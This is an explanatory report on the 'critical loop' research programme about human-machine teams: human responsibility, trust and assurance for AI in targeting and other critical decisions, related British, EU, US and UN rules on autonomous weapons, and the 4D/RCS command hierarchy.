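# Assured trust and autonomy in human-machine teams: the critical-loop approach to AI in decision-making

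## What the critical-loop approach is and where it comes from

The critical-loop approach is a line of research on teams of people and machines. It studies how an AI system can share in decisions that may cause serious harm while a person stays responsible for them. The name comes from a March 2022 symposium at Stanford and the resulting book, both titled "Putting AI in the Critical Loop". Much of the work has a military setting, but the same question arises with driverless cars and robots that look after elderly people at home.

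### One decision round the loop

In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, Gillespie (2022) discusses a pilot who is about to release a weapon and has onboard software that picks out targets. He calls this a well-known problem and a subject of international debate. He models both the human and the automated parts of such a team on the OODA loop, which describes decision-making in four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. In this report, a decision loop is any such repeated cycle.

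In one round, the aircraft's sensors might collect an image of a road. The software matches the shapes against what it learned in training and marks one as a military vehicle. The pilot considers that label alongside her briefing, her rules of engagement and the houses she can see near the road. She decides whether to strike, and then releases the weapon or turns away. Either way the scene changes, the sensors register the change, and the next round begins.

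The pilot and her software form a human-machine team, meaning at least one person and one machine that share a task and pass parts of it between them. She is the team leader, the one person responsible for what the team does. Whether to strike is a critical decision, because it can cause serious harm and someone must answer for it. Although the software formally has no part in that choice, it has already sorted the scene on which she decides, and she may never consider a vehicle that it fails to mark. Gillespie therefore lists the reliable identification of targets, non-targets and civilian objects among the main issues in this case.

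A pilot is *in the loop* if no weapon leaves the aircraft without her approval. If the software instead releases the weapon once its confidence is high enough, but she has ten seconds to press a stop button, she is *on the loop* because she supervises and can stop the action. Without the button, she is *out of the loop* and has no part in the action while it happens. These terms describe her role in one action, not her relation to the machine as a whole, so the same pilot can be in the loop for the weapon, on the loop for the autopilot and out of the loop for the filtering of the radar signal.

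People in the field use these terms loosely. *AI Welcomes Systems Engineering* (2020), written by the organisers of an earlier symposium, gives the Army's self-driving convoys as an example of humans "in-the-loop". It describes humans "on-the-loop" as "observers" of decisions, and its example is drones that fly beside an F-35 fighter. But an observer who cannot stop the drone is out of the loop. The claim that a weapon has a human on the loop therefore means little unless we know what that person can stop and how quickly.

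A machine's *autonomy* is its scope to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. The target-recognition software has very little. Gillespie also calls a team autonomous if it reallocates its own tasks as conditions change. In the simplest kind of team, the person assigns the tasks, the machines respond in fixed ways, and only the person adapts. In an autonomous team, if two threats appeared at once, the software might take over tracking one so that the pilot could think about the other. For Gillespie, good performance includes giving people enough time for considered decisions. The drawback is that the team leader no longer chooses which part of the system does what, but is still responsible for the result. Gillespie's solution is to give each part an "authorised power", a fixed range of actions it may take without referring to its superior.

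### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

The pilot cannot retrace how the software reached its label, especially in the seconds before release. If she acts on the label anyway, she trusts the software in a sense that comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do a particular thing that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something important to lose. Here, the lives of the people on the road are at stake, as is the pilot's own position in any later inquiry.

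Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him any. People will also cooperate with someone they distrust if an outside control removes the risk. Gillespie writes that trust can be seen as the team leader knowing that the system is reliable and well tested, with bounds to its action. On Mayer and colleagues' 1995 account, however, hard bounds reduce what the pilot stands to lose, so she can work with a machine that she does not need to trust very much. That may well be a better outcome than more trust, but a designer who achieves it should not claim to have increased trust.

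The definition may also not fit machines at all. Mayer and colleagues wrote it for two specific parties inside an organisation, where the trusted party is "perceived to act and react with volition". Gillespie quotes the definition without the condition about volition. Applying it to software seems defensible to the extent that the pilot's vulnerability is real, whatever she thinks is going on inside the software. But findings about how colleagues come to trust each other may not hold for a pilot and a piece of software.

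*Trustworthiness* is a property of whatever the pilot relies on, whereas trust is her attitude towards it. Gillespie defines trustworthiness as the "demonstrable likelihood" that a system behaves as its designers meant it to, whatever the conditions. Packt's *Trustworthiness of an IIoT system*, a textbook passage on industrial networks, credits this definition to NIST, the US standards institute. The evidence for trustworthiness includes safety, security, privacy, reliability and resilience. Under this definition, software that is right nearly every time is not yet trustworthy if nobody can demonstrate this.

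Two parts of this definition are hard to use. Software that performs as its designers intended can still be dangerous if they designed it badly, so the better test is whether it performs as required. No test programme can cover every possible set of conditions, but evidence can support a claim about specific ones, such as desert roads in daylight. The definition also leaves out the pilot, who may be tired or wrong. NIST has other definitions that do cover people. In one, under the glossary entry *trustworthiness*, NIST defines it as the attribute of a person or enterprise that gives others confidence in its qualifications, capabilities and reliability. With these changes, trustworthiness is the demonstrable likelihood that a system or person performs as required in given conditions. Calibrated trust is trust that matches this trustworthiness for the task at hand. Including the person matters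 because some researchers want machines to estimate how far they can rely on their human partners, an estimate known as artificial trust.

*Assurance* means showing, by evidence and by argument from that evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. *Putting AI in the Critical Loop* (2022), the announcement of the Stanford symposium, says that engineers have traditionally done this by following strict safety standards during development and then testing the system to demonstrate compliance. It adds that they have mostly done so for systems with bounded capabilities and similarly bounded human roles.

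They then list four reasons why autonomous teams are harder to test, drawing on a US Department of Defense working group:

- The number of possible decisions is too large for anyone to examine them all.
- The system's own decisions alter the environment to which it must next respond.
- Small local interactions can add up to behaviour that nobody foresaw.
- Designers have struggled to produce communication between person and machine that gives understandable and repeatable results.

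The last of these affects even the pilot's fairly modest software, because testing the labels alone does not show what a pilot will do with them. The organisers propose to address this with continual assurance, in which approval at the design stage is provisional and checking continues during operation.

### The symposium and the book

The 2022 meeting was the third in a sequence. The first two, in 2020 and 2021, were part of the symposia that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs each spring, and covered AI and systems engineering, the discipline of designing complex systems as wholes. The organisers of the 2020 symposium began from interdependence, meaning that what one team member can do well depends on what the others do. They held that interdependent team members are significantly more productive than the same individuals working independently, but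 that researchers had not studied this enough to build human-machine teams on it.

The 2021 symposium took place online. Its announcement opens with a remark by Jay Forrester, the creator of system dynamics, that we live in a "complex world of nested feedback loops" (AAAI, 2021). The organisers applied this to the human decision-maker, whose responses to an AI system's output go back into the system as inputs and can set off further effects in it. For instance, if the pilot rejects a label, that may change what the software shows her next.

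Trust and assurance became the main topics at the symposium of 21–23 March 2022. In their report on that spring's series for AAAI's magazine, Adler, Crandall and colleagues list it as one of nine symposia, reprint most of its announcement and note that the organisers filed no formal report. According to AAAI's *Call for Participation*, such meetings usually had 40 to 75 people.

The main product is therefore the book *Putting AI in the Critical Loop* by Dasgupta, Llinas and colleagues (2024), published by Elsevier in February. Of its seven editors, Prithviraj Dasgupta, Ranjeev Mittu and Donald Sofge work at the US Naval Research Laboratory, James Llinas at the University at Buffalo, Tony Gillespie at University College London and William Lawless at Paine College in Georgia, while Scott Fouse has his own consultancy. According to *NRL Researchers Release "Putting AI in the Critical Loop" Book*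 (Pasquini, 2024), the laboratory's editors co-organised the symposium, selected the manuscripts and managed the editing. Mittu told Pasquini that the topic matters to the Navy because AI may come into wide use where the consequences are high. The publisher's page carries a disclaimer that the views in the book are not necessarily those of the Navy or the Department of Defense.

The symposium and the book share three themes. *Collective intelligence* is the hope that people and machines can make up for each other's weaknesses because they are so different. *Bidirectional trust* means that people need to trust machines and that future machines may need to trust people. The third theme is continual assurance. The thirteen chapters of *Putting AI in the Critical Loop* range more widely, covering topics such as artificial trust, robot swarms, AI on the "tactical edge", human factors methods for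 defence, education technology and a humorous robot as a social partner. These topics are too varied for a single doctrine, and contributors to one chapter do not necessarily share the claims made in another.

The University at Buffalo's page for the book (Dasgupta and colleagues) showed one citation in Scopus, a large database of scholarly literature, in a copy dated 31 May 2026, more than two years after publication. That count is for the whole book's record and could well understate the book's use, because citations of single chapters may be recorded elsewhere. Still, it gives no reason to treat "critical loop" as an established term. Some of the editors have continued the work in two later books. *Interdependent Human-Machine Teams* (Lawless, Mittu and colleagues, December 2024) returned to metrics, law and trust, and *Bi-directionality in Human-AI Collaborative Systems* (Lawless and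 Mittu, July 2025) followed. The research programme is continuing, but it is hard to find much sign of influence beyond the people who run it.

### Two aims under one title

The symposium's title, "Putting AI in the critical loop", is easy to misread as another version of the motto "Humans are in charge; AI is 'in-the-loop'", which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI used at a 2022 conference (Stanford HAI, 2022). Both phrases reverse the familiar "human in the loop", which starts from a machine's process and adds a person to it. They start from an existing loop and add AI.

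The organisers use the phrase "critical loop" only in the title of their announcement and never define it. The most natural reading is a decision loop that critical decisions pass through. The organisers argue for asking less of the human. Without a high level of autonomy that people can rely on, they write, a system needs substantial operator involvement, which "severely limits operational gains" and creates new problems in interaction and in control that both sides can initiate.

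Gillespie, one of the book's editors, starts instead with human responsibility. His top requirement for any human-machine team is that an inquiry must be able to trace responsibility for every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies it. The approach thus aims both to give the machine more autonomy and to keep a person responsible.

These aims do not contradict each other outright. A ship's captain can reasonably be held responsible for much that the crew does while she is asleep, provided she had good grounds to rely on them. The organisers' complaint is also conditional, since it concerns systems whose autonomy is not reliable enough. The difficulty is that the pilot's time and attention are limited. Referring a question to her takes some seconds and reduces the team's gain, but if the software settles it alone, she may have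 to answer for a decision she did not consider. Gillespie accepts that a team leader cannot query every decision before the action follows, and he proposes triggers that would bring only defined types of critical action to her attention. Only evidence about people can show whether a pilot can judge those few cases well in the time she has left, after the software has been right a hundred times in a row.

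## Why a person should keep the critical decisions, and what the law requires

Gillespie's triggers would send a few defined types of action to the pilot and leave the rest to her software. But if the software is usually right, why should she get even those few? Gillespie's answer is spread across *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*. Put in order, it has four premises:

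- When an automated system causes serious harm, some person must answer for it.
- A machine cannot be that person.
- Nobody can fully predict what a machine will do if it has learned its behaviour.
- Some of the judgements involved, such as whether an action was reasonable, are legal and social.

If all four hold, a person has to answer for what the team does, and people should make the judgements that engineers cannot turn into fixed limits.

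### The case for human responsibility

Gillespie bases the need for an answerable person on the law. He writes that legal authorities presume humans are ultimately responsible for the actions of any automated system, including one in which AI replaces human judgement. This presumption is much more plausible for a machine than for harm in general, such as a death by lightning, because somebody chose to build the machine and switch it on, and an inquiry can examine those choices. The families of people who died on the road can then demand an explanation and compensation, and the air force can find out what to change. It does not follow that the person who answers has to be the pilot.

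The UN also holds that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, so states and the people who decide to use autonomous weapons remain responsible under international law, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Courts can hold non-humans responsible, and they often fine companies. But a company has money to pay damages and directors who can lose their jobs, whereas target-recognition software has neither. A parliament could make a program legally liable and force its owner to insure it, but then the owner would be paying. So the premise that a machine cannot answer for harm holds because of how our institutions work, and it may not always be true.

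"Unpredictable" would be a better word for AI than Gillespie's "non-deterministic", because many systems give the same output for the same input once their training has ended. Their behaviour is still hard to predict because the pilot's next road will not look quite like any road in the training images. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of a book on responsible military AI, gives the example of a camera at a slightly different angle. Systems that keep learning in service are harder still to predict. Gillespie describes a component whose behaviour has changed without the part of the system that controls it detecting the change. The component then responds to a command in an unexpected way, both parts try to correct the problem, and confusion is "highly likely".

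People are unpredictable too, so unpredictability alone does not favour people over machines. It does mean that designers cannot settle every case beforehand, and that someone has to answer for using the machine in a particular place at a particular time. It also raises a problem for the argument, because it seems harsh to blame a person for something nobody could foresee. Gillespie recognises this, and writes that the team leader cannot justify the system's decisions or be responsible for the consequences unless she knows what part machine learning plays in a decision and which component may act on it.

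Gillespie calls *reasonable* "a societal and legal term, not an engineering one". One of his examples is a robot that looks after an elderly person at home and offers a medicine, which the person refuses. The person has a legal right to refuse, and forcing the medicine on them would be assault. An engineer can easily program the robot to offer it again in five minutes. In Gillespie's design, the robot alerts someone outside after several refusals, because the case then needs a medical professional's judgement. Any number of refusals is easy to code, but choosing the number means weighing the person's health against their freedom, and engineering has no method for that. The law of war contains similar terms, such as "disproportionate", which has no unit of measurement. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that anyone who attacks must distinguish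 civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

Gillespie thinks learning algorithms may one day make such judgements robustly enough to meet legal challenges. He considered this unlikely with the technology of July 2022, but AI has improved a great deal since then. If the premise were only about what machines cannot yet do, it would get weaker as models improved. It is stronger as a claim about authority. Even a program that perfectly predicted what a court would find reasonable would not have the court's authority, and someone would have to answer for relying on the prediction.

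### What traceability does and does not require

Gillespie's traceability requirement summarises his view of the legal position. It covers "all decisions", including the filtering that the pilot never sees. An inquiry cannot trace decisions without records, so the system must log who or what authorised each action. The term "role-holder" covers a duty officer, even though a different person holds that post each shift. The word "supplying" means that the person accountable may work for the manufacturer.

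The requirement can be met without a person approving each action. The Phalanx and the Goalkeeper are automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. Engineers developed them in the 1970s without any AI. As Schraagen describes them, operators set limits such as the speed and angle of approach, and someone activates the gun. It then finds, tracks and shoots whatever fits those limits, including a friendly aircraft. The crew are only on the loop, meaning that they supervise the gun and can disable it but do not approve each shot. If it hits a friendly aircraft, an inquiry can still trace responsibility by establishing who switched the gun on, who set the limits and who accepted it into service.

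Approval does not guarantee traceability either. Suppose the pilot approves a strike on a vehicle that turns out to be a school bus, and the error goes back to someone at the supplier who chose poor training images two years earlier. If nobody recorded that choice, investigators will trace the error only as far as the pilot, because hers is the only name in the log. A rule requiring her to approve every strike would not help them find the person who chose the images.

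So one can accept Gillespie's argument and his requirement and still disagree about how much the pilot should approve.

### How much should the person approve?

The case for approving each critical act is mainly about timing. Whether a strike is lawful can depend on facts that exist only at the moment of the strike. For example, someone who set the weapon's limits that morning could not have known that a family would just have come out of one of the houses by the road. A News makes the related point that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where. Eggert, another contributor to Schraagen's book, argues (in Schraagen's account) that people's control of a weapon before activation hardly shows that they need no control afterwards. They may program it to attack enemy combatants, but the machine later picks the individuals, and it may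 not be clear why it picked one person over another.

I doubt that anyone could apply this to every weapon. A ship's crew, for example, has no time to approve each shot at an incoming missile, so requiring approval would in effect ban the defence. Supporters of the rule mostly do not try to apply it that widely. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Gillespie's triggers are narrower still.

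Schraagen goes further and argues that requiring approval of each act is often a poor form of control. He cites Cummings's warning that this approach can put operators into "a crucible of time pressure", with too much information and lives at stake. A Tomahawk missile aimed by planners at a well-mapped building may comply better with humanitarian law than a weapon directly controlled by a tired operator. He also cites Crootof's point about "meaningful human control", the phrase many states use for control that is more than nominal. If such control required the operator to know everything about the target area and to be able to call off the attack at any moment, the requirement would rule out whole classes of precision-guided weapons, and more civilians might die.

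Schraagen proposes instead that people set the bounds in advance. He calls this *bounded autonomy*, after Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason sensibly only within a simplified model of the world. He holds that machines, too, act autonomously only within simplified models. Schraagen separates "mission autonomy", which is what the system should do and within which constraints, from "platform autonomy", which is the weapon's own selection and engagement of targets once someone has activated it. Despite its name, mission autonomy belongs to humans. The commander orders a task, AI may help to draw up a plan, and the commander adjusts or approves it. The plan goes to the drone, with its conditions and constraints, only after that approval. In Schraagen's view, the people who designed and tested the weapon also exercise human control, as do the hundreds who may have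 worked on the choice of targets for months beforehand.

This is convincing for a fixed building on a good map, but less so for targets that move or appear suddenly. For these, Cummings would ask for certification, meaning rigorous tests showing that the weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances. Schraagen also relies on testing when he answers Eggert. He replies that if a weapon's choices after activation differ from what its commanders intended, it was not tested properly and commanders would not accept it. But later in the chapter he says that test conditions may not represent the conditions of use, that surprise is "ever-present", and that outside routine situations a commander has to decide on "fundamentally incomplete knowledge". I think he is right, and this weakens his answer to Eggert, because a weapon that passes its tests may still pick targets its commanders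 did not intend when it meets conditions the tests did not include.

Limits set before a weapon is activated work better for some targets than for others. The Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it, and civilians seldom carry radars. Schraagen accepts that the "real fear" is a drone that recognises faces and attacks people, but he again treats this as a matter of control before activation. Such limits seem weakest here, because a face match does not show whether the person is surrendering.

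Requiring a person's approval and setting limits in advance both make the person a check on the machine. Another view is that the two should be partners who check each other, so the machine may also challenge the person. Gillespie compares his system to a human team member who asks the leader to confirm an action or requests an alternative. The machine would also monitor the leader's workload and suggest how to reduce it.

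The best argument for such a partner may be the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts for a different purpose. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The automatic controls shut down the reactor and started the reserve pumps, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched the reserve pumps off, and more than a third of the core melted. The automatic system had a reading of the water level in the steam generator tank, but the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full.

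A machine that could object to the operators' command, and display the reading behind its objection, might have prevented the worst of this, but the control room was already full of alarms and the operators might have missed one more. The machine also should not be able to overrule the person, because it would then be unclear again who is responsible for the result. Gillespie lets the software that manages tasks make suggestions about the team leader's workload but not act on them, and his care robot may offer the medicine again but never force anyone to take it.

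### Who takes the blame

Elish focuses on what happened after the Three Mile Island accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Yet the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters, the workers had instructions to test valves in a way that saved time and money, and the control panel obscured the information the operators most needed. The presidential commission described systemic problems but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish thinks the operators deserve some blame, since their actions made things worse, but she objects that attention stopped with them.

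Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the nearest human operator who takes the blame when a highly automated system fails, although she had little control over it. The operator protects the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and Elish wrote in 2019 that this driver might face a charge of vehicular manslaughter.

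Elish chose a few famous accidents because they illustrate the idea, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. But they do show that it can happen even after official investigators have understood the wider causes. This is a real problem for anyone who wants the pilot to approve each strike, because her approval puts her name on every decision.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use, for instance in bail and welfare decisions. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". Green argues that most research finds people cannot reliably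 provide such oversight. If so, these policies help agencies adopt bad algorithms by pointing to a safeguard that does not work. They also let the agency and the vendor blame an algorithm's errors on the official who was supposed to catch them.

The same could happen with weapons. Target-recognition software that nobody would accept on its own merits might get through procurement because a pilot formally approves each strike. We can't tell from Green's sample how common the problem is, because he searched for recent policies and press stories, and ten of his documents concern two controversial risk-assessment tools. But the objection depends on whether people can do the checking, not on how common the problem is. If they can, much of the objection no longer applies.

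Green still wants people to be responsible, but he wants institutions to depend less on "human oversight", by which he means a person's judgement at the moment when the algorithm gives a particular result. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed human checks are effective. The public would then review this justification, which would need approval before the agency could use the algorithm. Some algorithms would be rejected whatever oversight came with them. Public review would be difficult for weapons because much of the evidence will be secret. It would be easier to require evidence that the human check on a weapon works, but meeting Gillespie's requirement would not produce that evidence.

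A good reply to Elish is that the law can look beyond the operator and hold the supplier responsible. Gillespie's requirement explicitly allows this. He also points out that much of the responsibility for safety falls on whoever specifies what the software must refer upwards. Schraagen compares blaming the operator to blaming a nurse for a medication error when the real cause is how the hospital organises its work. He mentions Cummings's view that industry and the military branches that buy its weapons should have to prove safety, rather than the individual commander.

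The reply only works if the supplier cannot easily pass the blame back to the customer, for example by saying that the customer used the system in conditions it was not designed for. A supplier that has to answer for its product will also want some say over how customers use it, and customers may not welcome that.

### Civilian law: Britain and the EU

Britain has gone a long way towards making suppliers responsible, at least for cars. The English and Scottish Law Commissions, which review the law for their governments, published their final report on automated vehicles in January 2022. According to Gillespie's summary, they considered levels of autonomy legally meaningless and treated a vehicle as either autonomous or not, with different laws for each. The organisations that supply and maintain the driving system are responsible for an autonomous vehicle, while the driver is responsible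 for any other. The vehicle must also record data for accident inquiries, and the distinction would be hard to enforce without that data.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely adopted this approach. A company, typically the manufacturer, takes on responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. That would remove much of the safety driver's exposure in a case like Uber's. But the car can issue a "transition demand", which gives the user a set period to take over, and the immunity ends when that period does. The moral crumple zone is now smaller, but it remains at the handover, where the outcome depends on whether a person who has not been driving can take over in time.

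The EU's AI Act relies more on the person who oversees the system. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. For certain systems that identify people remotely, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, so most high-risk systems could comply with a human on the loop.

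Green was writing about the Commission's proposal for the Act, which called human oversight, along with other measures, "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks of AI. His objection still applies to the final text, though less strongly. The duty to make oversight possible falls first on the supplier, and the warning about over-reliance covers the problem he describes. But telling people that they tend to over-rely on a machine may not stop them. The wording also leaves unclear whether "effectively" requires evidence that overseers catch errors.

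An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). As of late 2026, Article 14 shows what the EU intends to require but does not yet bind the suppliers of these systems.

### The US directive and the dispute with Anthropic

Neither law applies to the pilot, since the British one covers road vehicles and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. If she flies for the United States, the main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator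 can override it.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explained that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor contained the phrase "human in the loop". Anyone in the department who wanted to develop such a weapon had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows for limits that a commander sets in advance. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed. It acknowledged that the department was serious about having policies in place, but called the result an inadequate response to concerns that included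 accountability.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. On 24 July Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, described the update as pending and complained that people use "autonomous weapons" and related terms interchangeably. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

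Military doctrine suggests where US practice may be heading. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes unpublished targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April. The principles foresee a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They state that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but also warn of serious moral and legal dilemmas. These statements come from a chapter about the future, which does not authorise any particular weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is compatible with the doctrine only if "critical" covers a fairly narrow set of decisions or the doctrine describes something still some way off.

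While negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep safeguards against the use of its AI for autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic argued that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon answered that private companies should not be able to constrain military action.

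When the dispute became public in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage. Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation in March. In August she ruled it "illegal and baseless" (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026). She considered it retaliation against a critic of the government. The government said it acted because Anthropic refused contractual terms, regardless of the company's views on AI safety.

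Anthropic then lost a separate case about another designation under a different rule. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why". The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

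The dispute shows a difficulty with putting responsibility on suppliers, although neither ruling depended on whether a person must approve an attack. The majority reasoned in part that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that the department could reasonably fear the company would use them to block tasks the military considered authorised and necessary. To an engineer, a built-in limit on what a machine may do is a safeguard, but the customer may see it as a defect or a threat if somebody else controls it. Gillespie's requirement helps an inquiry find the responsible person, but does not specify who sets the limits when the supplier and the customer disagree.

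### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but existing humanitarian law applies to them. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a final report by consensus. The report contains elements for a possible instrument and leaves open whether it would be legally binding.

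Pressure for binding rules grew over the following weeks. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), the five states that voted against it were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked the convention's review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

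The conference in Geneva ended in the early hours of 21 November without a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference gave the governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying the *Guardian*'s reporting, says that Russia actively obstructed stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules.

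The experts will also have to decide which weapons the instrument covers, and Schraagen's review of definitions shows why this is difficult. Under the US definition, the ship-defence guns of the 1970s are autonomous weapons. Stricter definitions require a system to change its own rules or set its own goals, and no weapon now in service would meet them. Depending on the definition, a ban on "autonomous weapons" could therefore outlaw equipment that navies have used for decades or leave every current weapon untouched. The Red Cross avoids much of this problem by asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and for restrictions on the others. Someone would still have to specify how predictable a weapon must be and what its operator must be able to do after switching it on.

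## How a machine's authority to act is limited

Engineers can limit how a learned component may act on its decisions, even when nobody can predict those decisions. Gillespie bases a whole system on this idea in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*. No part of the system may act beyond its authorised power. If a part has no acceptable action within that limit, it must pass the decision to a higher level, and ultimately to the team leader, a step called *referral*.

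The structure comes from 4D/RCS, an older design for military robot vehicles that Albus, Huang and colleagues described in *4D/RCS* (2002). RCS stands for "Real-time Control System". According to Albus in *4-D/RCS Reference Model Architecture for Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, "4-D" comes from German work on machine vision and means three dimensions plus time. The engineers, most of them at NIST, copied an army's chain of command, in which each unit takes orders from one superior and commands its own subordinates. Gillespie chose the design because it shows where the system makes each decision and which part authorises the action. He accepts that another hierarchy that showed the same things would also work. Authorised power is a later addition from his own 2019 book.

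### The five levels

In 4D/RCS, each unit of the system is a *node*, which can be a person, a machine or a mixture. Gillespie arranges the nodes of a human-machine team on five levels. He thinks distribution networks suit this design because their tasks and progress are easy to measure. The last column of this table shows the five levels in an invented delivery firm.

| Level | Who or what is there | Main job | In the invented firm |
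|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team leader | Sets goals and priorities, resolves conflicts | The duty manager, who wants hospital orders to go first |
| 2 | Interface | Turns her aims into goals for the machines, monitors her workload, shows her the problems that lower levels cannot solve | Her screen and the software behind it |
| 3 | Dynamic task manager | Shares out resources among all the tasks | Software that assigns vans to deliveries |
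| 4 | Task managers | Each runs one task with the resources from Level 3 | One program for each delivery |
| 5 | Resources | Do the work | Vans, drivers and loading machines |

Level 3 is the lowest level with an overview of all the tasks, so it assigns a van to each delivery. It may also use outside information, including from the internet, and Gillespie wants strict control over this. At the least, each item should carry its source and an estimate of its reliability. Otherwise, the team leader would be at risk if a court later decided that the information was clearly unsuitable.

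Each node receives orders from only one node on the level above, so the chain of command forms a tree. Information can travel much more freely, and Albus and colleagues write that it could in principle flow between any two nodes. The duty manager can therefore look at the data behind any decision. But if she wants to move a van, her order has to go down the chain, and the levels below work out the consequences and report back to her.

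Higher levels plan further ahead and in less detail. In NIST's example of an army battalion, the lowest level plans the movement of a single motor 50 milliseconds ahead and makes a new plan every 5 milliseconds. A vehicle plans one minute ahead, and the battalion plans a day ahead. No node handles both a wide view and fine detail, which keeps the computing manageable. Gillespie expects the time scales of a human-machine team to divide less neatly.

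He is less clear about where humans are involved. In one passage he says a human is unlikely to manage tasks at Level 4, but later he describes people doing so within limits set by their employer. This matters because he relies on a clear separation between human and automated nodes to establish who is liable for what.

### Inside a node

Every node has the same five parts:

- *Sensory processing* interprets incoming data, for example that a van has stopped moving, and reports it to higher levels.
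- The *knowledge database* holds the information that all nodes on one level share.
- The *world model* represents the current situation and predicts what would follow from possible actions.
- *Value judgement* compares these predictions with the node's criteria for success and ranks the options.
- The *behaviour generator* acts on the result by giving tasks to the level below.

Albus and colleagues consider the world model a main difference between their design and robots that only react to their sensors. A node with a world model can predict that a diversion will delay another customer's order, so the action can be checked before anything moves. A purely reactive system would detect the delay only once the order was already late.

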